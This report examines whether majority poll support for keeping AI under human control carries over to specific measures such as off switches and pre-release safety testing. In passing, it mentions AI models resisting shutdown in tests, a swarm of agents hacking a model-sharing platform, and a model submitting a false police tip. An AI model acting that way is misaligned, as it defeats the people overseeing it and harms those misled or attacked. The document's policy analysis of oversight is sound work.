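# Whether public demand for human control of AI becomes support for specific oversight measures

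## What polls on human control measure

Human control of AI means that people can direct, correct and stop AI systems. Governments can pursue this aim through oversight measures, which are specific legal or technical requirements such as safety tests before a model's release, a license to build it, a cap on the computing power used to build it, or an off switch. Most Americans favor the general aim. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about 8 in 10 US adults said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important priority for the US government's approach to AI. How much of that support extends to any particular measure is harder to establish, and depends a good deal on what people had in mind when they answered.

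*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted online and by telephone from September 24 to 28. Respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried about speed than Republicans (76% to 54%), but similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control. The figure on pace looks reliable, because the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar share, 63%, from a survey seven months earlier, even though Pew also let people answer that they were not sure, and 16% did.

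In the poll covered by the Associated Press story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026), respondents rated how important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, along with several other goals. Protecting workers scored about as high as human control, and most adults also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did the same for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, so respondents were not simply rating every goal as vital. But when someone rates both human control and economic growth as very important, those ratings don't show whether they would support a safety rule that slowed growth.

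### Different meanings of control

The AP reporters spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured a line of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. He also brought up the film *Terminator*. Either concern could lead a person to say that AI should stay under human control, but addressing each would require quite different laws.

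AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that a system has become so capable that its developers can no longer correct it or shut it down. Much of the public seems to understand control as a question of who makes decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, release on parole or an earlier slot for medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. More people would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% accepting it in hiring and 26% in parole decisions.

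This preference is fairly firm. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% wanted a human as well as AI to read medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate. Few AI polls include that kind of concession in the question.

Narrative Strategies (2026), a public affairs firm, asked 1,033 registered voters about both worries. Eighty percent were concerned that AI could make decisions about people without enough human judgment or a clear way to challenge mistakes, and 73% that AI would become so powerful or widely used that companies, governments or people would have difficulty controlling it, so many voters hold both concerns. The firm also asked them to choose up to two things that would do most to build their confidence that major organizations were using AI responsibly. Human review of important decisions was the most common choice, at 29%, while only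 14% chose having companies test their systems before use. Asking about organizations' use of AI probably led voters to think about decisions rather than dangerous models, but the answers suggest that human review is the safeguard that comes to mind first.

Kristen Soltis Anderson, a Republican pollster, finds an even more personal meaning of control in *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. For workers, control is about what they do and produce, and whether they are the ones who gain from it. For business owners and executives, it is partly about property, and 86% agreed that their business should prioritize full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models it uses. Anderson also writes that, when pollsters ask voters to choose, they lean toward worrying more about AI disrupting the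 economy than about AI falling out of human control.

The 8 in 10 people who endorsed human control in the AP-NORC poll therefore probably had different kinds of control in mind. A rule requiring a loan officer to review every automated refusal would satisfy many of them but do nothing about a runaway model. A cap on computing power might help with a runaway model but leave many of them unsatisfied. A measure can lose some of these people's support without their changing their minds, because it addresses a kind of control they were not thinking about.

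### Why a principle can be more popular than a policy

Long before anyone polled on AI, political scientists documented a gap between people's views on broad aims and their views on specific policies. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril, in *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), used surveys from 1964 to score the same people twice, once on general statements about government power and individual initiative, and once on particular programs, such as federal aid to education and medical insurance for the elderly. Half of Americans scored as conservative on the general statements, yet about two thirds scored as liberal on the programs. Later writers call the general opinions symbolic and the opinions on programs operational.

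Naming a specific measure can raise support as well as lower it. Free and Cantril found more support for specific measures than for the general idea behind them. Similarly, a voter who dislikes AI regulation in general may still support a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The more familiar gap is the opposite one, in which people support a principle more than the measures that would carry it out. The best-known evidence for it concerns race. In *Racial Attitudes in America* (1985), Howard Schuman, Charlotte Steeh and Lawrence Bobo followed decades of survey questions and separated those about principles from those about implementation. By the early 1980s, about nine in ten white Americans said that Black and white children should go to the same schools. White support for federal action to integrate schools had never been much above half that level, and it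 fell during the 1970s. Some respondents presumably endorsed the principle without meaning it, while others may have meant it but objected to busing or to federal enforcement.

Distrust of the enforcer could matter for AI too. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with it. People who want AI under human control have no obvious institution in mind to control it. Most people still support regulation when pollsters present the case against it. Rutgers found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation, with little difference between the parties. Support for strict regulation is about 20 points lower than support for human control, but the two surveys drew their samples differently, so the size of the gap is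 only a rough guide.

In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), Philip Converse analyzed interviews that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Converse concluded that on some issues a small group held firm views while most of the others answered more or less at random. If that is right, a poll on an obscure policy can show a clear majority even when few respondents have a firm view of it. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than a lack of opinions, and that people's underlying attitudes were steadier than their answers.

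The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran a similar check for AI, interviewing the same 1,241 adults in late winter and again in the summer of 2026. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 on how AI will affect the country and 0.55 on whether to build data centers in their area, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relation. The correlation for people's reports of how often they used AI was 0.66. Views of AI's impact were therefore about as stable as people's reports of their own behavior, and more stable than Converse's work would lead one to expect. However, the interviews were only about four months apart, compared with two years in Converse's work, and Annenberg published no such correlation for its question on regulation.

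In that question, Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the summer, 68% said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much, and 1% were unsure. The results were similar in the earlier wave, when 65% said too little. In that earlier wave, Annenberg also asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Just over half said the federal government and 15% the states, but 33% were unsure, even though almost everyone in the same sample could say whether the government had done enough.

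### Background checks on the ballot

Gun policy shows how large the gap between support in polls and support at the ballot box can get when a popular idea becomes a proposed law. US federal law requires licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers, and universal checks would extend that requirement to most private sales. The Dispatch's *Why Issues Don’t Change Votes* quotes Nate Cohn, a *New York Times* political analyst, as saying that expanded checks routinely get more than 80% or 90% support in polls. Maine and Nevada voted on the idea in November 2016. On election day, Fortune's *4 Gun Control Measures Are Expected to Pass on Tuesday* (2016), a Reuters story, said that opinion polls suggested it would pass in both states.

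Maine voters rejected a 2016 initiative on background checks for gun sales, which Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)* records as a proposed state statute. It lost by 394,157 votes to 366,770, or roughly 52% to 48%. Those counts come from an opponent, the NRA, in *“Universal” Background Checks Aren’t as Universally Popular* (2019), but they fit the percentages in The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?*. Supporters had outspent opponents by more than five to one, so a lack of money does not explain the defeat. Nevada's measure passed by less than one percentage point, according to Governing's *Voters Across the Country Get Tough on Guns* (2016).

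Maine's result fell more than 30 points short of national support, which was 80% or more. The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence, describes Cohn's wider comparison of four Democratic-leaning states that voted on checks for guns or ammunition between 2014 and 2016. Support fell far short of expectations in those states too. Cohn also observed that Hillary Clinton did better than expanded background checks in the same states. That could not have happened if 80% or 90% of voters had voted in line with their stated preference.

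The implications are disputed. Mellman (2022), in *Polls vs. initiative results*, observed that Cohn's case extended beyond guns and called into question the value of issue polls in general. Moore (2022), in *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'*, disputed the idea that voters do not mean what they tell pollsters. On this view, national polls and state ballots measure different things, which seems closer to the truth. A poll respondent reacts to a sentence about background checks, while a voter has had months of advertising from both sides, reads a legal text or a summary of one, and can keep the current law by voting no. In Maine and Nevada, opponents attacked the drafting of the measures and the burden on ordinary gun owners, neither of which comes up in a one-line poll question. A person could therefore sincerely favor checks and still vote against that particular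 law.

Nevada's law assigned the new checks to the FBI, but the FBI declined to run them, and in December 2016 the state's attorney general concluded that nobody could enforce the requirement. The legislature passed a replacement in 2019.

Guns might be a special case because the opposition is unusually committed. In "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in every state on 39 policies across a range of issues and compared it with the law. State policy matched the majority view only about half the time, though it did so more often on issues that attracted more public attention. Matsusaka (2025) cites several later studies with similar results, and found that state legislators' votes agreed with majority opinion 66% of the time.

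Half is a useful base rate for estimating whether a policy with large majority support will become law, though it is probably too high for new AI laws. Some of the matches Lax and Phillips counted were cases in which the majority liked the existing policy and the legislature only had to leave it alone. A new federal law has to pass both chambers of Congress and survive a possible veto.

### How the question moves the answer

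Several features of survey design affect poll results on AI, some in a predictable direction. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. Since the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with both statements, even though they contradict each other.

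Agree/disagree questions about AI also encourage people to agree out of politeness or haste. A statement that people should keep control of powerful machines gives respondents almost nothing to disagree with, so some of the agreement it gets comes from those habits.

The share of people who say they worry about losing control of AI can depend on the format of the question. In the Narrative Strategies survey, 73% of voters said they were concerned about AI becoming hard to control when asked about that alone. When the same voters were given a list of possible worries and could tick all that applied, 46% ticked humans losing control of powerful AI systems. The wording differed a little, and the first question also covered AI that was merely "widely used". Even so, about a quarter of the sample seems to have expressed concern about control only when asked about it on its own.

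A forced choice deals with acquiescence by making people pick between two stated options, so they cannot say yes to everything. However, the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research and polling group, asked likely voters to choose between a ban on new data centers in their community and an alternative. The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI regulation, and 38% when it was data centers with AI safeguards. The description of the ban was identical both times. Neither figure is the true level of support for a ban, and quoting only one omits the effect of the alternative.

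Conjoint experiments avoid this problem by varying many things at once. A researcher shows each respondent two proposals, such as two AI bills, and asks which they prefer. Both bills list the same features, such as who does the testing, what the penalties are and how much the rule costs, but a computer fills in the details at random. The researcher then compares how often people chose bills with and without a given feature. If bills with mandatory testing win 56% of the time and bills without it win 44%, testing adds 12 points on average across the other details. A positive average doesn't mean that most people favor the feature. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in "What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?" (2022) that a minority with strong feelings can produce a positive effect for a feature that most people mildly dislike.

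The polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg draw on panels that begin with a random sample of the population. Rutgers, Narrative Strategies and AIPI used opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers who answer online surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample resembles the country in traits such as age and education, but they cannot weight for whatever makes someone join a survey panel, or for people who click through without reading. Pew once asked opt-in respondents whether they held a license to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Such careless yes answers add to acquiescence, so a very high level of agreement is least trustworthy when it comes from a bare agree/disagree question on an opt-in panel. Narrative Strategies cautions that a traditional margin of sampling error does not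 strictly apply to its sample.

Sponsors also influence what polls show, mostly by choosing what to ask and what to publicize rather than by inventing numbers. A group that favors AI regulation is unlikely to pay for the wording that makes regulation look worst, and an industry group has the opposite incentive. Findings that hurt the sponsor's case are therefore more credible. Alex Bores, who had made AI safety a theme of a failed run for Congress, launched an organization in September 2026 that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of respondents said AI was moving too fast, and that AI came last among 13 issues respondents cared about.

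That last result concerns salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. People can easily hold a view on AI and never act on it. A legislator who votes against the wishes of 8 in 10 constituents risks little if almost none of them will remember the vote at the next election, and may risk more by annoying the few who would. Cohn made the same point about guns, where Republicans never seem to suffer politically for opposing background checks.

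### The AI Policy Institute poll of June 2026

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), reports a survey that put both general statements about control and a long list of specific measures to the same people. AIPI favors regulation of advanced AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using opt-in panels from the supplier Cint Exchange. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The stated margin of error is 4.2 points. A simple random sample would need only about 545 people for that margin, so weighting reduced the survey's effective sample size by nearly half. The margin for the roughly 339 Republicans is about 7 points, which is too wide to make much of small partisan differences.

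The full questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains three different kinds of question. Three items on control, including one on an off switch, are bare agree/disagree statements, and they drew between 82% and 86% agreement. One of them combines the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems with the claim that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Respondents who doubted the risk but would have welcomed Congress looking into it had no way to say so.

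Eight other items describe a proposal, give a sentence or two from supporters and critics, and then ask for support or opposition. The proposals include testing by government experts, protection for whistleblowers, export controls and shared international standards. Each had majority support, ranging from 55% to 71%. Opposition ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 6% to 8% on the control statements, and more people were unsure. Among the same respondents, support was 11 to 31 points lower for these proposals than for the control statements, which give a principle without a specific policy or an opposing argument. Not all of this gap is due to format, because a person can want AI under control without supporting export restrictions.

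The remaining policy items are mostly forced choices. AIPI says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the questionnaire only partly supports this. In the choice between regulatory guardrails and no regulation, AIPI described guardrails as requiring models to address extreme risks, including AI that helps create biological weapons or evades human control, and mentioned no drawback. It described the no-regulation option as leaving users with all the responsibility for illegal activity, and mentioned no benefit. Respondents chose guardrails by 78% to 8%, but the margin would probably have been smaller with more balanced wording. The support/oppose items are better evidence of whether people still support a policy after hearing objections, because they include critics' warnings about red tape and slower innovation.

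To its credit, AIPI published the wording of every question, which makes these criticisms possible. It also reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov, a large polling company, to repeat a set of its questions with the same wording, and that YouGov's results closely matched its own. This gives some reassurance about the panel but none about the wording, since both surveys used the same wording.

### Four questions about any oversight measure

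The research on principles and policies, and the experience of Maine and Nevada, suggest four things to ask before treating a majority for human control as a majority for a particular measure:

1. Does support hold when pollsters name a mechanism?
2. Does it hold against costs, counterarguments and alternatives?
3. Do people rank it high enough to act on?
4. Does it survive drafting and enactment?

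To measure support for an oversight mechanism, it is useful to compare responses to a general statement with responses to one that specifies who would act, what they would do, and whom it would affect. "There should be an off switch" leaves open whether the company or the government would control the switch and which systems it would cover. Support may rise when the statement includes these details, as Free and Cantril's results would suggest, or fall, as Schuman's would.

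Polls can partly test whether support for a measure survives when people consider its costs and alternatives. A support/oppose question with arguments is a better test than a bare statement, several forced choices between different alternatives are better than one, and a conjoint experiment can estimate what people would give up for a measure. None of these methods reproduces a campaign in which opponents spend months looking for an argument that works. When voters have decided an issue directly, the result should count for more than a poll on the same subject, with some allowance for the ballot wording and who turned out.

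The size of a majority is a poor measure of how much priority people give to AI, as Bores's poll showed. To measure priority, pollsters have to ask where people rank AI in a list of issues, whether a candidate's position on it changed their vote, and whether they contact their representatives about it.

Bill texts, amendments, votes and vetoes show how a measure was drafted and enacted. They can be used to check whether the law that passed still contains the provision people said they supported, since a bill can keep its title and lose the clause that made it popular. The provision also has to work once it is law. Nevada voters approved background checks in a statewide vote after a contested campaign, but it then turned out that no agency would carry them out.

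## An off switch for the most powerful systems

An off switch was the most popular measure in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, and one of the least defined. Among likely voters, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. The statement did not specify who would hold the switch, how it would work, when anyone could use it or what it would cost.

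The same voters had just read two other statements about control, and answered them in much the same way.

| Share who agreed | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Losing control is a serious risk and Congress should ensure someone addresses it | 84% | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it | 82% | 84% | 79% | 83% |

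Party made little difference, and the 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the off switch is within the margin of error for groups of this size. Age mattered more. AIPI found that 74% of voters under 35 wanted the off switch, which implies that about nine in ten older voters did. Among voters under 35, 77% wanted Congress to act. These younger voters were also less worried about AI in general, and only half of them preferred required government review of new models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

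The poll does not show how much priority voters give an off switch. While 74% said AI would become a more important political issue, that is a prediction about politics, not a ranking of their own concerns.

### How much of the 86% comes from the question

In the same poll, AIPI asked eight other questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support for the off switch was therefore 8 to 27 points higher than for those proposals, which came with an opposing argument or a rival option.

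Some of that lead probably comes from acquiescence. In Schuman and Presser's experiment on crime, acquiescence added about 8 or 9 points to agreement with each of two opposite statements, assuming it raised both equally. An effect of that size would explain all of the off switch's lead over mandatory safety standards, which 78% chose over no regulation, but only about a third of its lead over government testing for national security risks, which got 59%.

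The effect could be larger on an opt-in panel like this one, or smaller if voters hold firm views on the subject. It is unlikely to account for most of the 86%, since agree/disagree questions about AI don't always produce a consensus. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks and 37% disagreed. However, Verasight also let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, which 27% did, while AIPI's only other option was "not sure".

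Other explanations are just as plausible. Voters may like the idea of an off switch more than that of a safety review. Question order may also have raised support, since respondents reached the control statements after six questions on government oversight, two of which mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents to see the statement alone, the statement with critics' objections, or a version that named who would hold the switch. AIPI reports using split samples for several topics, but its published questionnaire doesn't mark any of the policy questions as going to only part of the sample.

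Support for an off switch could change a good deal if the question named who would hold it. In the same poll, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release, while 59% supported letting government experts do the testing. Both questions included objections, but they differed in other ways, so the 12-point gap is only suggestive. Voters might not prefer a switch held by companies either, since 74% of adults in Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

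Polls that describe a way to shut AI down, or what would be lost in a shutdown, are hard to find and may not exist. The closest ones are about safety rules in general and mention slower development as a downside. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, with 9% opposed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower progress, while 9% preferred faster progress with fewer rules.

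People clearly still support safety rules when a question mentions slower development. But slower development is hardly a drawback for the majority of adults who already think AI is developing too fast. Switching off a system that a hospital or a bank relies on would be a different kind of drawback, and neither question mentioned it.

### Chips, models and data centers

Lawmakers have proposed several versions of an off switch. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a full shutdown capability. The EU's AI Act provides for a stop function in high-risk systems, and some federal bills of 2026 would allow emergency halt orders. AIPI acknowledges that its question specified no mechanism. It describes three places where a switch could act, each of which would give control to different people: the chips that AI needs, the model while people are using it, and the data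 center that houses it.

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes many thousands of specialized chips. A government could require a license to buy or operate that many chips. It could also require hardware attestation, in which a chip proves electronically what it is and whether it is running approved software. A regulator, or a chipmaker acting for one, could then block the use of these chips by refusing or withdrawing permission. This would work best before or during training. In an emergency it would be slow, unless permission to run the chips expired every few hours or days.

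Controlling chips is much less effective once a model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and people can copy them like any other file. Someone with a copy could run the model on older chips, or on a group of chips too small for the regulator to track.

The second place to put a switch is around the model itself. Most people use frontier models over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Within minutes, and without waiting for anything like a national emergency, that company can cut off one customer, disable one dangerous ability or stop the model altogether. This is the fastest and most precise kind of switch, but it leaves the decision with a company that may lose money by using it.

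Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a switch that works by telling the model to stop is less dependable than one that ends the program from outside. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, neither kind of switch can stop the copies that other people run on their own computers.

A data center's operator can already cut its power or network without the model's cooperation, so the legal question is who may order the operator to do it. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with help from the campaign group ControlAI (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The text, in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow later regulations to give the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Computer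 Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the threshold as a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security.

In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel told the Commons that the power would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, in British data centers. Ministers could use it before any harm occurred if they had enough evidence that something would go wrong. Sobel added that most of the public would be surprised to learn that no such power exists. If he is right, and if Americans also assume that their own government has this power, some people who endorse an off switch in polls may think they are endorsing current law.

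An order to close a whole data center would also shut down every other service in the building. A British minister also has no authority over a data center in Virginia, which might be running a model that British firms rely on, or a copy of it. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, and ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

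Researchers who favor an off switch consider much of this unsolved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists open questions about who should control the switch, when they should press it, how to protect it from human hackers or an AI trying to shut down other systems, and how widely models could spread before a switch became infeasible. It suggests that one possible test for keeping a model from spreading is whether the world could still build an off switch after the model's open release.

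That test shows how much the word "guaranteed" in AIPI's statement requires. If the most powerful systems must always have a working off switch, nobody may publish their weights, and companies must protect those weights from theft. A ban on publishing weights would draw opposition from researchers and smaller companies that build on open models. Most of the 86% who agreed with the statement had probably never considered whether they wanted such a ban.

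### What companies have promised

Some of AI companies' own commitments only loosely resemble an off switch. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The agreement gave nobody a way to stop a model that was already running, though some news reports called it a kill switch.

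On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story. It would also treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the model finished its task. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that neither users nor the businesses operating the models could override the shutdown rule, and that any AI system a model delegates work to would also have to honor shutdown instructions.

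The rule on delegation matters because AI agents now work in large groups. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the discussion about safety was urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. An operator who stopped one of those agents would still have had to find the rest.

In the draft, Microsoft also states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. This removes, at least for Microsoft, one possible objection to switching a model off. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its constitution for Claude that it is deeply uncertain whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status.

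In a post on X on October 10, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described another kind of switch, an "emergency brake" that would let an authorized person pause or stop a model in the middle of a task. It was one of seven principles he set out for companies that use advanced AI, according to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, links the post to a series of incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

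Nadella wanted companies to assume that any model might be compromised and to keep the controls outside it. This is a sounder basis for an off switch than the draft code alone, which depends on training a model to accept shutdown and could fail if that training fails. Nadella's version also gives a switch to the business using the model, which may notice a problem before the developer does. But the same model could keep running elsewhere after that business switched it off.

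No outside body can enforce either commitment as it stands. Nadella's post is advice that no company has to follow. Microsoft put its draft code out for six weeks of public comment and plans to use the final version to guide model development from 2027. It can still rewrite the code, and it will itself judge whether its models comply. The code covers only in-house models, although Microsoft also sells access to models from other developers. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive marketing, but that would punish the company afterwards without stopping the model.

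A statute can make a company's promise legally binding. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If one of these developers included a commitment on shutdown in its framework, the state could seek a penalty if the developer broke it, but the developer would still have written the commitment.

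## Safety testing and independent review before release

Pollsters have asked about pre-release testing more often than about any other oversight measure. In this testing, someone checks a finished model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before the public can use it. Most Americans support it, with support ranging from 59% for one version to 89% for another. Proposals differ on who runs the tests, whether a company may decline them, who sees the results and what happens if a model fails.

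The highest figures come from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a survey of 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19. Eighty-nine percent would require AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share would require an independent third party to review those systems before deployment. More than half strongly supported each rule, and 11% opposed each. Eighty percent would let the federal government block the release of a risky system.

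Verasight gave no arguments against either rule and offered only four answers, from strong support to strong opposition. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute had asked likely voters about a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Its question included arguments from both sides and a "not sure" option. Of those voters, 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it, and 16% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, support was 85%, only 4 points below Verasight's figure. Most of the difference between the two polls may therefore come from people with no firm view, rather than from people whom the critics persuaded.

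Another Verasight question suggests that many people lack a firm view when asked about a real case. Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

### Who should run the tests

AIPI asked about testing and standards in several ways.

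| Proposal or choice | In favor | Opposed, or preferred the alternative | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Government experts test for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
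| Government-led rather than company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |

The least popular item describes something the government was already doing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). AIPI's item described this kind of cooperation and included critics' warning that it could give the government too much influence over private companies. Support was higher for a formal review process and higher still for a legal duty to test, so voters did not simply prefer the mildest option. As with the off switch, support may also depend on who is in charge.

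Gallup's 2025 survey asked who should run safety tests on AI before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% each company. People could evidently pick more than one, since the shares add up to more than 100%. Independent experts probably lead partly because they are separate from the government and the companies, both of which many Americans distrust.

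People agree less on who should write the rules. In the Gallup survey, 54% said the government should create them and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, while only 16% would let each company write its own. AIPI's respondents had to choose one option, and under the company-led option, companies would both set the standards and judge whether they met them. That probably made it less attractive than a shared industry code would have been.

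Many people would let industry help write the rules, but few expect it to act mainly in the public interest. In a Verasight survey, 43% said the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed primarily to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were designed primarily to protect the public. Another 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33% did not know. In a safety dispute between the government and a company, 49% would generally give the final say to the government and 16% to the company, while 35% were not sure.

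### The University of Maryland simulation

Most polls give respondents a few seconds and, at best, one sentence from each side. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation instead takes respondents through a simplified version of what a legislator might do, in which they read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and then decide. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the results of the program's survey on AI, conducted with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material to make sure that the briefing was balanced and the arguments were the strongest in use.

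The full questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took about 20 minutes. Respondents read in a briefing that AI could help create new drugs, detect tumors earlier and add several trillion dollars to the world economy. They also read that AI programs had given out false information, broken regulations and treated some groups unfairly. The briefing then explained that a government can either act after a product has harmed people or prevent the harm in advance, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

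The main proposal covered new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job, medical coverage or government benefits. The government, or a third party it had verified, would test each program for legal compliance, security, privacy and bias, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents read ten arguments, alternately for and against, and rated how convincing they found each one.

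| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | It should wait for evidence of a problem, because caution slows innovation and raises prices | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | 84% | Industry moves faster than government and has already volunteered to test | 64% |
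| Untested software wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 62% |
| Health insurers have used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies lose customers if they harm them, so the market will fix this | 59% |
| AI can treat minorities, women and older people worse | 77% | Federal officials could put their own bias into the tests | 69% |

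A majority of respondents found each argument convincing, and in each pair at least 41% must have found both sides convincing. Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read, as Schuman and Presser's respondents did, but a person can also accept that testing slows innovation and still want testing. More respondents found the supporting arguments very convincing (33% to 47% for each) than the opposing ones (19% to 25%).

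The most convincing argument against the tests was that federal officials could use them to impose liberal or conservative values on AI. Sixty-nine percent of respondents found it convincing, as did the same share of Democrats. A campaign against a testing law would probably do better with that argument than with warnings about lost innovation.

After reading all ten arguments, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70% gave it more than 5. At least 9% of respondents therefore favored the proposal but found it tolerable at best.

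In the same survey, 78 percent would let the government audit decision-making programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. Seventy-four percent would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained their AI and where the data came from, which would support safety testing. Unlike the disclosure in Verasight's poll, this information would go to officials rather than the public.

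The program had asked about all three measures in March 2024, and opinion had barely moved.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 72% | 74% |

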